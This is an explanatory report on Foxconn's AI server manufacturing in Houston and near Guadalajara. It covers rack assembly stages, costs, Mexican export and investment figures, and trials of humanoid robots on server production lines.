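# Foxconn's AI server plants in Houston and Guadalajara, and its expansion in North America

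## How an AI server is built, and where Foxconn stood in North America before October 2024

Foxconn, formally Hon Hai Precision Industry of Taiwan, is the world's largest contract manufacturer, which means it builds products that other companies design or sell. It has built up two North American sites, in Houston, Texas, and near Guadalajara in the Mexican state of Jalisco, to make AI servers around Nvidia's chips for American data centres. People disagree about whether US tariffs and trade rules brought that work to North America or customers wanted it there anyway. They also disagree about how many jobs will come with it, because *Foxconn Will Reportedly Use AI Humanoid Robots to Assemble NVIDIA Hardware* (Johnivan, 2025) described talks about putting humanoid robots on the Houston line.

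### From chip to finished rack

The machine is the NVL72 rack, a cabinet that links 72 graphics processors (the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI) and 36 Grace processors (general-purpose chips that manage them) so they work as one computer. The first version, the GB200, and the second, the GB300, both use graphics processors from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The next generation is called Vera Rubin.

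Nvidia designs the chips and pays other companies to make them. The silicon comes from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*. Most of the packaging, which means mounting bare chips and fast memory close together on one carrier, also happens in Taiwan. A Blackwell package holds two very large chips and eight stacks of memory, according to *Vera Rubin*, a study by Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

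Two such packages and one Grace processor form what Nvidia calls a superchip. The industry numbers the stages of production that follow. In Gigabyte's *Server Manufacturing Levels*, L6 is a bare server without its main parts, L10 a complete server, L11 a full rack and L12 a group of racks. Gigabyte warns that usage varies from maker to maker, and Chu and colleagues use L6 for the circuit board alone. At that stage, machines solder the processors and their power parts to a board. Foxconn and Wistron, another Taiwanese manufacturer, do most of this work for Nvidia.

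The boards then go into compute trays, flat liquid-cooled units that slide into the rack. Each tray holds two boards, with two Grace processors and four graphics processors between them, so a rack's eighteen trays hold 36 Grace processors and 72 graphics processors. Blackwell trays are slow to assemble because workers have to thread easily scratched cables through a crowded chassis by hand. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that the cable-free Vera Rubin tray cuts assembly from two hours to five minutes. At those rates, assembling all the trays for a rack would take an hour and a half instead of 36 hours. Chu and colleagues count only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron as able to automate assembly of the new tray.

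Rack assembly is the last factory stage. Workers slide in eighteen compute trays and nine switch trays, which carry signals between the graphics processors, and fit the power shelves and coolant pipes. The GB200 rack design, which Nvidia released to other manufacturers in October 2024, has four cartridges at the back of the cabinet that hold more than 5,000 copper cables. The trays plug into power, data and coolant connections hidden from the front. Pushing all those connectors together puts about 6,000 pounds of force on the frame, and Nvidia added over 100 pounds of steel to withstand it.

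HPE, a US company that sells the GB300 rack under its own name, says the rack weighs 3,300 pounds (about 1.5 tonnes) with coolant inside and normally draws 132 kilowatts of power, with a peak of about 155. The older GB200 rack weighs about 3,000 pounds, according to TechRadar. Air alone can't remove that much heat, so in HPE's GB200 rack, liquid removes 115 of the 132 kilowatts and air removes the remaining 17. A pumping unit sends the liquid through metal plates on top of the chips and passes the heat to the building's water loop. One of the units HPE supplies can serve at most eight racks.

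All of this plumbing has to work before the rack leaves the factory, so testing is a much bigger job than it was for ordinary servers. ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, toured a laboratory where the Taiwanese company ASUS tests such racks with up to 1.1 megawatts of power, enough to run about eight at full load. Its reviewers pointed out that an air-cooled laboratory cannot reproduce the problems of distributing coolant at these power levels. Once a rack passes, the factory crates it, and the buyer takes over at the loading dock. The shipping weight is nearly 4,000 pounds, according to Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), an analysis on the website of the venture investor Wing.

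### What a rack costs, and why the last stage moves first

Nvidia has never confirmed a list price for its AI server racks, and estimates vary widely. A source told Tom's Hardware that a GB200 rack costs $2.8 million to $3.4 million and a GB300 rack $6 million to $6.5 million. Morgan Stanley estimated about $4 million for a GB300 rack and $7.8 million for its Vera Rubin successor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. The best evidence is probably the purchase orders that Data Gravity reviewed in August 2026, in which a GB300 rack cost just under $5 million. Those orders were small, and the biggest buyers will pay less.

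Very little of that money pays for putting the rack together. In the same purchase orders the compute trays made up about 87% of the value. Power shelves, cold plates, steel, cabling and assembly labour together came to under 8%, or less than $400,000 on a $5 million rack. So a country that wins the last stage can book enormous exports while doing a modest share of the work. Mexico's trade figures look like that. It exported $82.9 billion of computer servers in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026), and over the twelve months to June about 94% of such exports went to the United States. In the same half-year it imported $28.4 billion of goods from Taiwan that customs already classed as servers. (The gap between the two numbers isn't Mexican value added either, since chips and other parts can enter under other headings.)

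This stage moves readily partly because the finished rack is the first product in the chain that is awkward to ship. The 72 graphics modules in a GB300 rack are worth about $3.4 million and are light enough to send by air. The rack is 2.5 metres tall, weighs a tonne and a half, and is full of joints and connectors that a long journey can presumably disturb. If a test reveals a leak or a bad cable, a plant within trucking distance of the data centre can fix it in days.

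Building close to the buyer also makes late changes easier. Chu and colleagues describe the front half of a GB300 tray as highly customised, with each large cloud company choosing its own network cards, power modules and management boards. Time in transit is also expensive. A $5 million rack written off over five years costs the buyer roughly $83,000 a month, and it earns nothing during a month at sea, while the next generation of chips gets closer.

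Server assembly is easy to move only in comparison with chip manufacture. A plant that tests dozens of racks at once needs several megawatts of electricity and the chillers to match, but it can buy both in most industrial regions. Chip manufacture depends on specialised equipment, materials and engineers that Taiwan took decades to gather. The OECD found that Mexico runs a trade deficit in chips and has no specialisation in any part of their supply chain, including raw materials and manufacturing equipment. Shipping costs also give companies little reason to move chip production.

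Some board production, like final assembly, can be done outside Asia. Wistron has opened a 324,000-square-foot plant in Fort Worth, Texas, that makes superchips for the GB300, according to Nvidia's *Built in Fort Worth*.

### Foxconn's business

Foxconn was founded in 1974 and became famous for assembling Apple's iPhones. By 2024 it was also a major Nvidia supplier. It was reportedly the only maker of the modules that held Nvidia's earlier A100, H100 and H200 processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Foxconn builds Mexico plant for Nvidia as Chinese decoupling continues*, and it also made AI server boards for Amazon and Google. Fortune (2024) credited AI servers for Foxconn's results reported in August 2024, in which quarterly revenue rose to NT$1.55 trillion ($48.1 billion) and profit rose 6% to NT$35 billion ($1.1 billion). The company expected AI servers to bring in more than NT$1 trillion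 in 2025 (Mexico News Daily, 2025).

Those 2024 figures mean Foxconn made a little over two cents of profit on each dollar of sales. Even a tariff of a few per cent would wipe out the profit on a rack if Foxconn had to bear it, so the company has to consider where its products cross a customs border. Thin margins also give it a reason to take on more stages of the work. Tu (2026), in *Foxconn's AI infrastructure edge goes beyond assembly*, says the company now offers components, AI racks and whole modular data centres, and presents the combination as a way to get from design to deployment faster.

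### Two decades in Mexico

In 2008, sixteen years before the AI plants, Foxconn already had close to 12,000 employees in Guadalajara, Reynosa and Chihuahua City, according to Site Selection's *Foxconn Finds San Jeronimo* (2008). It was also putting $185 million into the first phase of a plant at San Jerónimo, on the border with New Mexico, to make computers, laptops and servers. Francisco Uranga, who ran the company's business operations in Latin America, said customers wanted production closer because of fuel costs. Foxconn chose San Jerónimo because the Mexican government had just approved a free trade area there, a special customs zone. The state of Chihuahua also offered a road, training money and a payroll tax incentive, but Uranga said of the customs zone: "They could have given us nothing else, and we would have done it."

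San Jerónimo later grew to about 7,000 staff, working mainly for Dell, according to Evertiq's *Electronics manufacturing grows in Mexican Juárez region*. Foxconn also took over Motorola's mobile phone plant and Cisco's television set-top box plant in Ciudad Juárez, and Sony's television plant in Tijuana. FreightWaves' *Taiwan-based electronics maker investing $500M in Mexico* puts the total at four factories and about 20,000 workers. That count is surely too low because it leaves out Guadalajara, where Foxconn had staff in 2008 and where Taipei Times (2025) mentions an existing Foxconn facility in the municipality of El Salto.

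The product lists in such articles had also gone out of date. Other Taiwanese manufacturers in Mexico were making the same change as Foxconn. In *Lo que no sabías sobre la industria de ensamblaje de servidores* (2026), a guest column in El Financiero based on factory visits, Shao Lin Hu describes how they moved from BlackBerry phones, laptops and Amazon's Alexa devices to ordinary servers and then AI servers. Hu credits the AI server makers with more than 70,000 direct jobs in the country. The column is favorable to the industry, so the jobs figure deserves some caution, but the sequence of products matches Foxconn's. These companies already had assembly lines, managers and customs arrangements in Mexico when server orders began to grow.

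By the spring of 2024, Foxconn was already making AI servers in Mexico for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Mexico News Daily's *US tech giants want AI-related hardware manufactured in Mexico*. The Journal's sources were unnamed, and the American companies did not confirm the report. Firmer evidence came in August, when Foxconn announced a $241.2 million investment through its China-based subsidiary, Foxconn Industrial Internet, which was already producing AI servers at a Ciudad Juárez plant that dates from 2005, according to Mexico News Daily's *Foxconn to invest US $241M in AI server manufacturing in Chihuahua* (2024).

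Both customer requests and trade rules encouraged suppliers to make servers in Mexico. Dell and HPE had asked their suppliers to move some server production to Mexico and Southeast Asia to depend less on China, DIGITIMES reported in April 2024, citing the Journal, which attributed the investment in Mexico to the USMCA. This trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (T-MEC in Mexico) replaced NAFTA in July 2020 and lets goods cross the three countries' borders duty-free if they count as North American. Goods shipped from a Mexican factory count only if they meet the rule of origin for that product, which specifies what work must be done in the three countries or how much of the value must come from them.

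In February 2024 Foxconn also bought a 421,600-square-metre site in Jalisco for 453 million pesos (about $27 million), intending to use it for AI servers. This was eight months before it announced the Guadalajara plant and well before the tariffs of 2025 and 2026, so those tariffs cannot explain why Foxconn chose Mexico. US tariffs on Chinese goods, in force since 2018, might be part of the reason.

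### Houston before the AI plants

Foxconn's history in Houston begins with Compaq, a computer maker that grew up in northwest Harris County in the 1980s. Foxconn made the metal cases for Compaq's computers and set up next door to save on transport, according to Houston Northwest Chamber's *Compaq's New Legacy*. Compaq merged with Hewlett-Packard in 2002, and Hewlett-Packard later moved its manufacturing out of Texas. Foxconn stayed and found other customers, including Apple. In October 2009 it began a $1.5 million conversion of factory and warehouse space on Compaq Center Drive, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2009).

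A much larger project followed in 2024, a $50 million addition to Foxconn's building on Fallbrook Drive. Foxconn registered it with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, with work scheduled from June 30, 2024 to February 2025. The plans were for three air-conditioned server rooms, an electrical room and an outdoor chiller area, covering 22,541 square feet. That comes to about $2,200 a square foot, which suits heavy power and cooling equipment far better than ordinary factory floor, so the rooms were probably meant for running and testing servers. In the fall of 2024, Foxconn also bought ten more acres nearby, behind the Sam Houston Race Park.

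## The Guadalajara plant, from the October 2024 announcement to the end of 2026

Foxconn announced its Mexican plant on October 8, 2024, at its annual technology day in Taipei. "We're building the largest GB200 production facility on the planet," said Benjamin Ting, a senior vice president in its cloud business. Young Liu, the chairman, told reporters that the plant was in Mexico and that its capacity would be "very, very enormous". An unnamed Mexican government source told Reuters that the city was Guadalajara (Lee, 2024, *Foxconn building Nvidia superchip facility in Mexico, executives say*). Enrique Alfaro, then governor of Jalisco, confirmed the project (The Guadalajara Reporter, *Governor confirms 'transformative' Taiwanese megachip plant in Jalisco*).

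The location was already largely known. Nvidia had described a new Foxconn factory in Guadalajara four months earlier, and Foxconn had owned its Jalisco site since February. *Hon Hai acquires land in Mexico for AI server expansion* (Brown, 2024) places that site in El Salto, a municipality on the edge of Guadalajara.

Foxconn did not say what the plant would cost or when it would open, as Mexico News Daily noted in *Foxconn says it will build huge Nvidia 'superchip' plant in Guadalajara*. The Financial Times added only that the building would be 450 metres long.

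### Cost and capacity

Tom's Hardware soon called the Guadalajara factory a "$0.5 billion plant", but the same article describes the $500 million as money Foxconn had already invested in Chihuahua, a different state, so the figure is almost certainly a mix-up. A better estimate came in March 2025 from Alfaro's successor, Pablo Lemus, who put the investment at about $900 million. Foxconn declined to comment, according to Bloomberg's *Foxconn's mega-AI plant ready in a year despite Trump tariffs* (2025), so the estimate rests on the word of Lemus, who as a politician had an interest in giving a large number.

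The capacity figure is harder to use because its time period and unit are both unclear. Tom's Hardware gave it as 20,000 servers, "presumably per month". The article uses "server" for a whole NVL72 rack, while others in the industry use it for just one of the eighteen compute trays in a rack. The four possible readings differ enormously, as the table shows at a rough price of $3 million per GB200 rack.

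| Reading of "20,000 servers" | Racks a year | Value a year |
|---|---|---|
| Trays, per year | about 1,100 | $3.3 billion |
| Trays, per month | about 13,300 | $40 billion |
| Racks, per year | 20,000 | $60 billion |
| Racks, per month | 240,000 | $720 billion |

The last reading is absurd. The middle two would mean that one plant accounted for about half or more of Mexico's computer exports in 2025.

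### What the plant makes

Reuters described the plant's work as "bundling" superchips, Tom's Hardware as making motherboards and servers, and Bloomberg as making servers. The Guadalajara Reporter wrongly called it a chip manufacturing facility; the chips come from TSMC in Taiwan. Madison Huang identified the product more specifically, as Blackwell HGX systems, in *Foxconn Trains Robots, Streamlines Assembly With NVIDIA AI and Omniverse*, a June 2024 post on Nvidia's blog. HGX is Nvidia's name for a board with eight graphics processors. Manufacturers build it into more conventional servers, which lack the GB200's Grace processors.

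These accounts are compatible if the site does several stages of the work. In Huang's post, a robot arm picks up a finished Blackwell server, so the plan included at least some complete servers. It probably included board production too, because when Foxconn bought the El Salto land, it said the site would complement its centres in the United States and Vietnam for surface-mount work (soldering components onto circuit boards), according to Circuits Assembly. The site is therefore best described as a server plant that probably also makes boards, for both HGX and GB200 products.

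It is less certain whether complete NVL72 racks leave Guadalajara. *A Shipment of Servers Equals 1,000 Cars* (Smith and Murray, 2026), a Financial Times article that Al Bayan published in Arabic, reports that factories in Ciudad Juárez assemble servers into refrigerator-sized racks and truck them across the border into Texas. It describes the Guadalajara project only as a server plant.

### Planning the line in simulation

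Foxconn planned the production line in a digital twin, a detailed computer simulation of the factory, before the real factory existed. Engineers designed the assembly lines and the robots' work areas in Siemens software, then combined all the three-dimensional drawings into one virtual building in Omniverse, Nvidia's simulation platform. There they could test positions for dozens of robot arms, each weighing hundreds of pounds, and for thousands of sensors and cameras. Moving an arm in the simulation costs almost nothing, while moving an installed one means stopping work and paying for changes.

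Foxconn then used the same virtual building to train robot arms from manufacturers such as Epson to see, grip and move objects, and to pass a camera over a product when something was in the way. In one of Huang's examples, an arm lifts a server onto a self-driving cart. The carts, from the Taiwanese company FARobot, were trained to map the floor as they moved and to steer around obstacles, whereas older factory carts follow painted lines. A separate program planned their routes. Foxconn's developers could test all this software in simulation and then load it onto the physical machines.

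During construction, Foxconn's teams also used the model to check that builders had put equipment in the right place, according to Nvidia's *Foxconn Expands Blackwell Testing and Production With New Factories*. Foxconn planned to copy finished lines to its other sites. Both Nvidia posts report that Foxconn expected to cut the plant's electricity use by more than 30% a year, but neither gives a baseline. Nvidia sells the software, so its posts are weak evidence of what Foxconn gained, though they are good evidence of how it planned the line.

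### Construction and first production

The project had two phases, an expansion of an existing Foxconn facility in El Salto and a new plant nearby. According to the later of the two posts, from the end of 2024, the Mexican facility would start production in early 2025. This is consistent with Foxconn still applying to El Salto in March 2025 for permits to begin the new building. Lemus expected the new plant to open in late 2025 or early 2026, and Cindy Blanco, the state's secretary of economic development, promised tax incentives. Lemus also said that companies had told him they would keep working in Mexico whatever President Trump did about tariffs.

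Foxconn evidently started with existing buildings. In October 2024 Foxconn Industrial Internet, the group's server subsidiary, agreed to buy its parent's factory buildings and equipment in Tlaquepaque, another municipality of greater Guadalajara. The price was 924 million pesos ($46.2 million), according to Tang's *Foxconn Unit to Buy USD46.2 Million Mexico Plant for AI Server Boost* (2024). Foxconn had begun making AI servers in Jalisco by late summer 2025, according to *Foxconn invests US $168M to expand AI server production at Jalisco plant* (Mexico News Daily, 2025), which relied on Taiwan's United Daily News.

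Foxconn was still short of space that autumn. In October 2025 its subsidiary FII AMC Mexico leased a factory building in an El Salto industrial park for ten years, at a total of $20.2 million, according to Hon Hai's stock-exchange filing on the lease (2025). The filing gives the area as 22,143 square feet, but its conversion into Taiwanese units is correct only if the figure is in square metres, so the building is more than ten times larger than stated. In December the same subsidiary paid a sister company 1.95 billion pesos for building improvements, according to Hon Hai's *Announcement on the acquisition of Assets Related to the Improvement of Buildings* (2025). The payment stayed within the group and may have been for work already finished.

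In August 2026, months after Lemus's opening date, Smith and Murray still wrote that Foxconn "is building" the plant outside Guadalajara. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has confirmed that Mexico already makes the company's AI supercomputers, according to Nacinovich (2026), in *Ni Taiwán ni EE.UU*, but he was referring to the country, not this plant. Most likely, as of late 2026, Foxconn makes AI servers in older and leased buildings around Guadalajara while the large new plant is unfinished or only partly in use.

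Foxconn does not appear to have published an output figure or a headcount for the site. The number of jobs may be modest. Smith and Murray found that these highly automated factories create far fewer jobs per dollar invested than car-parts plants. At Pegatron, a Taiwanese manufacturer with five plants in Juárez, a supervisor who used to oversee 10 to 20 workers now oversees two to four.

Nobody has shown that the plant became the largest in the world. Ting's claim was about GB200 production, and Nvidia had moved on to the GB300 and then Vera Rubin before anyone reported that the new building was complete. By August 2026, Smith and Murray were making the much safer claim that it was "one of the largest" plants for servers with advanced Nvidia chips.

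### Foxconn's money and Mexico's investment figures

Foxconn's investments in FII AMC Mexico, the subsidiary that bought the El Salto land, are the clearest sign that it is still expanding. It added about $45 million and then $168 million in August 2025, according to *Foxconn invests US$168 million more in Mexico, likely for AI servers* (Chung and Huang, 2025). It added another $124 million in March 2026 and gave no purpose beyond long-term investment, but industry sources said the money was for AI servers, according to *Foxconn to invest more in Mexico, likely to expand AI server capacity* (Chung and Huang, 2026). A further $89.5 million seems to have followed in May, but the only account is an automated summary, *Foxconn subsidiary Cloud Network Technology Singapore acquires shares in FII AMC MEXICO* (Washinmura, 2026), which gives the year inconsistently.

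Those four payments come to about $427 million. Adding the $241.2 million of August 2024, which went through the same channel according to Mexico Business News' *Foxconn Invests US$168 Million to Expand AI Server Production* (2025), brings the total to roughly $670 million. That is well short of Lemus's $900 million, and some of it surely went outside Guadalajara, since Mexico News Daily reported that the 2024 payment was for Ciudad Juárez. Foxconn could have borrowed the rest or paid for it out of local profits, but the payments can't confirm Lemus's figure.

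Mexico's official statistics seem to contradict even these sums. According to *Taiwán gana terreno en la industria de IA en México* (Tapia, 2026), the economy ministry recorded only about $40 million of direct investment from Taiwan in all of 2025, while Taiwanese manufacturers were filling millions of square feet of industrial parks. Foxconn's two payments in August 2025 alone were more than five times the recorded investment.

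The $40 million figure is probably low because Foxconn paid through a subsidiary in Singapore, Cloud Network Technology. A statistic that classifies investment by the country a payment comes from would count that money as Singaporean. Rent on a leased factory is also not direct investment. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how much Taiwanese companies are building in Mexico.

Jalisco's total avoids this problem because it covers investors of every nationality. The state received $1.256 billion of foreign direct investment in 2025, according to *Inversión Extranjera Directa en Jalisco al cuarto trimestre de 2025* (2026), a report by IIEG, its statistics institute. If the full $900 million had been invested that year, it would have made up more than 70% of the total. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the spending was spread over several years or that the governor's figure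 included things the statistics leave out.

### How much of Mexico's server exports comes from Foxconn

The export figures clearly show that production in Mexico has grown in value. Server exports tracked by S&P Global Market Intelligence grew by 172.1% over the twelve months to June 2026. The Wall Street Journal used the same data in September. Guancha's *Nearly 100% of AI Equipment Goes to the United States* (2026), a Chinese account of the Journal's article, presents that growth rate and the 94% American share as if they covered only the first half of the year, like the $83 billion total.

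S&P calls its category "computer servers" and gives no customs code. Servers are usually classified under heading 8471, automatic data-processing machines, which also covers laptops and other computers. *Dónde 'se fabrica' la inteligencia artificial* (Quintana, 2026) reports that Mexico's exports under that heading rose 144.8% in 2025 to $85.4 billion, and reached $53.2 billion in the first four months of 2026. S&P's category grew by 210.8% in 2025, so it must be narrower than heading 8471.

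Smith and Murray found that Mexico supplied 40% of US server imports in the early months of 2026. Its share was worth $46.9 billion, just behind Taiwan's $53.5 billion, and it overtook Taiwan in May. Smith and Murray do not give a customs code for these figures. Very little of the servers' value comes from Mexico. A senior economic official in Chihuahua told them that Mexico could realistically hope for 3% to 7% local content in each server, compared with 39% in cars.

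These figures are not broken down by company, so they can only set a ceiling for Foxconn in Guadalajara. *Chihuahua y Jalisco dominan 80% del nuevo poder tecnológico exportador* (Tapia, 2026) reports that Chihuahua produced 52% of Mexico's exports of computers, communications equipment and other electronics in the first quarter of 2026, and Jalisco 27.4%. If Jalisco's share of heading 8471 was the same, the state exported about $9.6 billion of computers in the quarter, or $38 billion at a yearly rate. That total includes exports by rivals such as Jabil and Flex.

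At 20,000 trays a month, the output of Foxconn's plant would have been worth slightly more than all of Jalisco's computer exports. Either the plant was running far below its planned capacity in early 2026, or that planned capacity was much lower than Tom's Hardware presumed.

### Fewer units, worth more

CCIA, a lobby for technology companies that opposes tariffs on servers, argues that the boom comes mostly from higher prices and that Mexico is not sending more machines. It used US Census data on "digital processing units", a name that appears to match one subheading of 8471. The number of units imported from Mexico fell 9% between 2019 and 2025 while the average value rose three and a half times, according to CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026). Through August 2026, the number of units was down another 24% from a year earlier, and value more than doubled.

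The conclusion depends on what counts as a unit, though the numbers may well be right. Eighteen compute trays could count as eighteen units at the border if shipped separately, but as one if bolted into a rack. If the factories made as many machines as the year before but shipped a quarter of them in racks of eighteen instead of separately, the count would fall by about 24%, the drop that CCIA found.

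The size of the price increase also suggests that the product changed. If total value doubled while the number of units fell by 24%, the average unit was worth at least 2.6 times as much as a year earlier. Moving from a GB200 rack at about $3 million to a GB300 rack at about $5 million would raise the price by only two thirds. More expensive memory and newer chips account for part of the increase, but a shift from single servers to whole racks would explain the rest more easily.

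Racks can't also explain the fall since 2019, because GB200 racks only began shipping around the end of 2024. The more likely cause for those years is a shift from many cheap computers to fewer powerful ones, since one AI server with eight graphics processors can cost as much as dozens of ordinary machines. CCIA is right that the import bill can rise without Mexico shipping more machines, but Mexico isn't necessarily making fewer when the count falls. Liu told investors in March 2026 that Foxconn's worldwide shipments of AI racks could double that year. If those racks replaced servers that once crossed the border individually, the Census count could keep falling while Foxconn's production grew.

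## The Houston plants and their humanoid robots, 2025 to 2026

Foxconn's recent expansion in Houston includes a factory for Apple and another for Nvidia. News reports often treat them as one, an easy mistake because they are almost the same size. Apple said in February 2025 that a 250,000-square-foot server factory would open in Houston in 2026, and in October 2025 Nvidia described a Foxconn plant there of 242,287 square feet. Apple's servers run its own AI services, while the Nvidia plant builds machines for Nvidia's customers. The humanoid robots Foxconn announced are for the Nvidia plant.

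### The Apple plant

In 2025 a Foxconn affiliate paid $142 million for buildings at 8718 Fairbanks North Houston Road and leased them to Q-Edge, Foxconn's Houston manufacturing subsidiary, according to The Real Deal's *Foxconn to pour $72M into Apple AI server manufacturing facility in Houston* (2026). Q-Edge told the US International Trade Commission in December 2025 that it would make motherboards as well as AI servers for Apple data centres around the world, so some of the output will presumably leave the United States.

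By August 2026 this plant was making AI servers for Apple, according to TechSpot's *Apple will begin assembling Mac Minis at Foxconn's Houston plant*. Neither Apple nor Foxconn appears to have published how many.

Foxconn is also enlarging it. The $71.9 million project, reported in July 2026, will add at least 74,000 square feet, with a production area, offices and a break room, and should be finished in early 2027. That is about $970 a square foot, less than half the rate for the server rooms Foxconn planned on Fallbrook Drive in 2024. It is still high for ordinary factory floor, so the budget probably also covers power and cooling equipment.

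Foxconn is due to start assembling Apple's small desktop computer, the Mac mini, at the plant before the end of 2026. Foxconn is paying for the assembly line, which will have a new 170,000-square-foot space separate from AI server production. Any total for Foxconn's Houston floor space that includes this line overstates how much is for AI servers.

### The Nvidia plant

In April 2025 Nvidia announced that Foxconn would build AI supercomputers for it in Houston and that Wistron would build them in the Dallas area. Nvidia expected both sites to increase production within 12 to 15 months, or between April and July 2026. Two people familiar with the plans told Reuters that GB300 production in Houston would begin earlier, in the first quarter of 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *Nvidia, Foxconn in talks to deploy humanoid robots at Houston*, 2025).

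In October 2025, Nvidia gave the plant's size and said Foxconn was designing and simulating the building in Omniverse, as it had for the Guadalajara plant. TechInformed reported that the companies were also using Nvidia's software to plan routes for self-driving carts and check quality with cameras. Neither company appears to have said what the plant cost.

It is unclear whether the plant has reached volume production. In *Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant*, Wen-Yee Lee paraphrased Foxconn's statement that month as describing a plant "that produces AI servers for Nvidia", but the planned start was still months away. In March 2026 a Foxconn engineer spoke of a server production line in Houston that would assemble GB300 machines. In July, in *Wistron opens first US mass-production plant*, Aaron Lee (2026) of the trade paper DIGITIMES called Wistron's new Texas factory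 the first of its kind among Nvidia's manufacturing partners. Taken literally, this means Foxconn's Houston plant was not yet in mass production.

The claim may be narrower than it looks. Wistron's factory makes circuit boards, and its GB300 board was the first made in the United States, according to Aaron Lee's *Wistron launches first US-made Nvidia GB300 compute baseboard*. A plant that puts imported boards into trays and racks might not have counted in the comparison. Companies also tend to claim firsts when they open factories. Foxconn probably had a GB300 line running in Houston by mid-2026, but nobody seems to have published an output figure, and there is no good evidence that the volume was large.

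On December 1, 2026, Nvidia announced that Foxconn would be the first manufacturer to build modular AI data centres to Nvidia's DSX POD reference design, and would build them in Houston. Foxconn will install and test Vera Rubin computers inside each container before it leaves the factory. The first units are due in early 2027, and a customer whose site is ready could have one running 14 days after delivery, according to Yicai's *Nvidia and Foxconn to produce modular AI computing units in Houston* (2026).

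AI containers appeal to customers because they are faster to set up. DIGITIMES's *Foxconn's Texas plant to mass-produce Vera Rubin AI containers in early 2027* (2026) points out that a large data centre can take years to build, and that governments in Europe and America are looking harder at the power, land and environmental damage involved. A container moves some of the construction work into a factory, though the site still needs its power supply. Containers are also far more awkward to ship across an ocean than racks, so the case for making them near the customer is even stronger.

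### From talks to a trial of fewer than ten robots

The robot plan became public in June 2025, when Reuters reported that Foxconn and Nvidia were discussing using humanoid robots at the new Houston factory. Its two sources said that humanoids had never helped make an Nvidia product and that no other Foxconn AI server factory had them on a production line. The companies wanted the robots working by the first quarter of 2026. The sources didn't know how many there would be or what they would look like. Foxconn was developing its own humanoids with Nvidia and had also tried some from the Chinese manufacturer UBTech.

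Foxconn confirmed the plan on October 28, 2025, saying that Houston would be among the first factories to use humanoid robots running Nvidia's Isaac GR00T N model on production lines. The first-quarter target came from Reuters' sources in June, though later articles often attribute it to the October announcement.

In March 2026, near the end of the first quarter, Wei-Jiun Lee, a senior robotics engineer at Foxconn, gave a much more modest account at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference. He told Tuddenham and Sahota that Foxconn would put "fewer than 10" humanoids on a Houston server line in mid-April (*Foxconn's Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says*, 2026). Asked when the robots would move on to harder work, he said, "We don't have a timeline." Foxconn declined to comment on the scale of the plan.

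It is unknown whether the trial began on time. Tuddenham and Sahota published on April 20, after the planned start, and still wrote that Foxconn was "about to" deploy the robots. In June 2026 Nvidia described Foxconn's wheeled humanoids as "operating in its factories" but did not name Houston. That description is the best evidence that some are in use. Neither company appears to have published any speed, error rate or staffing figures for humanoids in Houston.

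### How the robots work

The robot Foxconn showed at GTC has a human-like upper body with two arms, mounted on a wheeled base. Foxconn had also planned a version with legs. Leo Guo, who runs the robotics business at Foxconn Industrial Internet, said in May 2025 that the wheeled version would cost less. Legs also have little advantage on a flat factory floor, and a wheeled robot can't fall over when a motor loses power.

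A conventional factory arm repeats a programmed path, so it may miss a part that is a centimetre out of place. Nvidia designed GR00T N to handle such differences. The model takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction in ordinary language. One part of the model interprets the scene and the instruction, and another turns the result into a short series of movements. The robot carries these out, and the process repeats with new camera images. Nvidia supplies a general model, which a manufacturer trains further for its own robot and tasks.

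As with the robot arms for Guadalajara, Foxconn does much of that training in simulation, using several Nvidia programs. Isaac Teleop lets a person control a robot remotely to record examples of a task done well. Isaac Lab runs large numbers of practice attempts, and developers test the result in Isaac Sim.

The simulation never exactly reproduces friction, flexible materials or the feel of a connector sliding into place, so engineers have to correct the robot's behaviour on the real line. Guo said at GTC that the work continues after deployment because each robot collects data for training the next version. That data is also a reason to start with a handful of robots, even if they are slow.

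Foxconn has trained the robots on tasks of very different difficulty:

- **Moving parts** is the easiest, because a gripper can tolerate small errors in position.
- **Fastening screws** requires control of force as well as position. The robot has to sense resistance, or it will strip the thread or leave the screw loose.
- **Inserting cables** is the hardest. A cable bends while the robot holds it, the socket allows very little error, and the robot's own hand can block its camera.

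In May 2025, Foxconn was training humanoid robots to insert cables. At GTC in March 2026, Tuddenham and Sahota saw them moving parts, fastening screws and handling materials, but did not mention cables. The robots had fixed grippers, which engineers planned to swap for other tools depending on the task.

Delicate work of this kind is still an active research problem. Researchers have long used simulation to teach robots to walk, but they are only now using it widely for jobs like connecting cables and aligning gears, according to *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), an Nvidia post from November. In the same post, Nvidia introduced GR00T 2, a successor to the model that Foxconn announced for Houston.

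### What Nvidia's own tests found

Useful figures exist for other robots doing similar work. In October 2026, Nvidia and Foxconn said that robots had improved the success rate of important steps in GB300 assembly (Focus Taiwan, *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates*, 2026). The robots worked on test trays, which Nvidia uses to check its computing systems before customers receive them. Nvidia did not describe the robots as humanoids or say they were in Houston.

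The robots had two jobs. One was to pick up a busbar (a metal bar that carries power), put it in place and fasten it with screws at 16 points. The other was to plug in two large and two small connectors with cables attached. ServerNews' *The Machines That Make the Machines* (2026) gives these results:

| Task | Success rate | Target rate | Time | Target time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the busbar | over 95% | 99.5% | 160 seconds | 124 seconds |
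| Plug in the cables | 90–95% | none reported | 40 seconds per cable | 72 seconds for all four |

At a 95% success rate, a robot gets one busbar in twenty wrong, ten times the failure rate Nvidia is aiming for. If the success rate for cables applies to each one separately and failures are independent, a robot would get all four cables right on only 66% to 81% of trays. It would also take 160 seconds, more than twice the target. Somebody has to find and fix the failures, which uses up much of the labour the robot saves. Nvidia said the technology was not ready for mass deployment, partly because of trouble coordinating the robots as they plugged in connectors.

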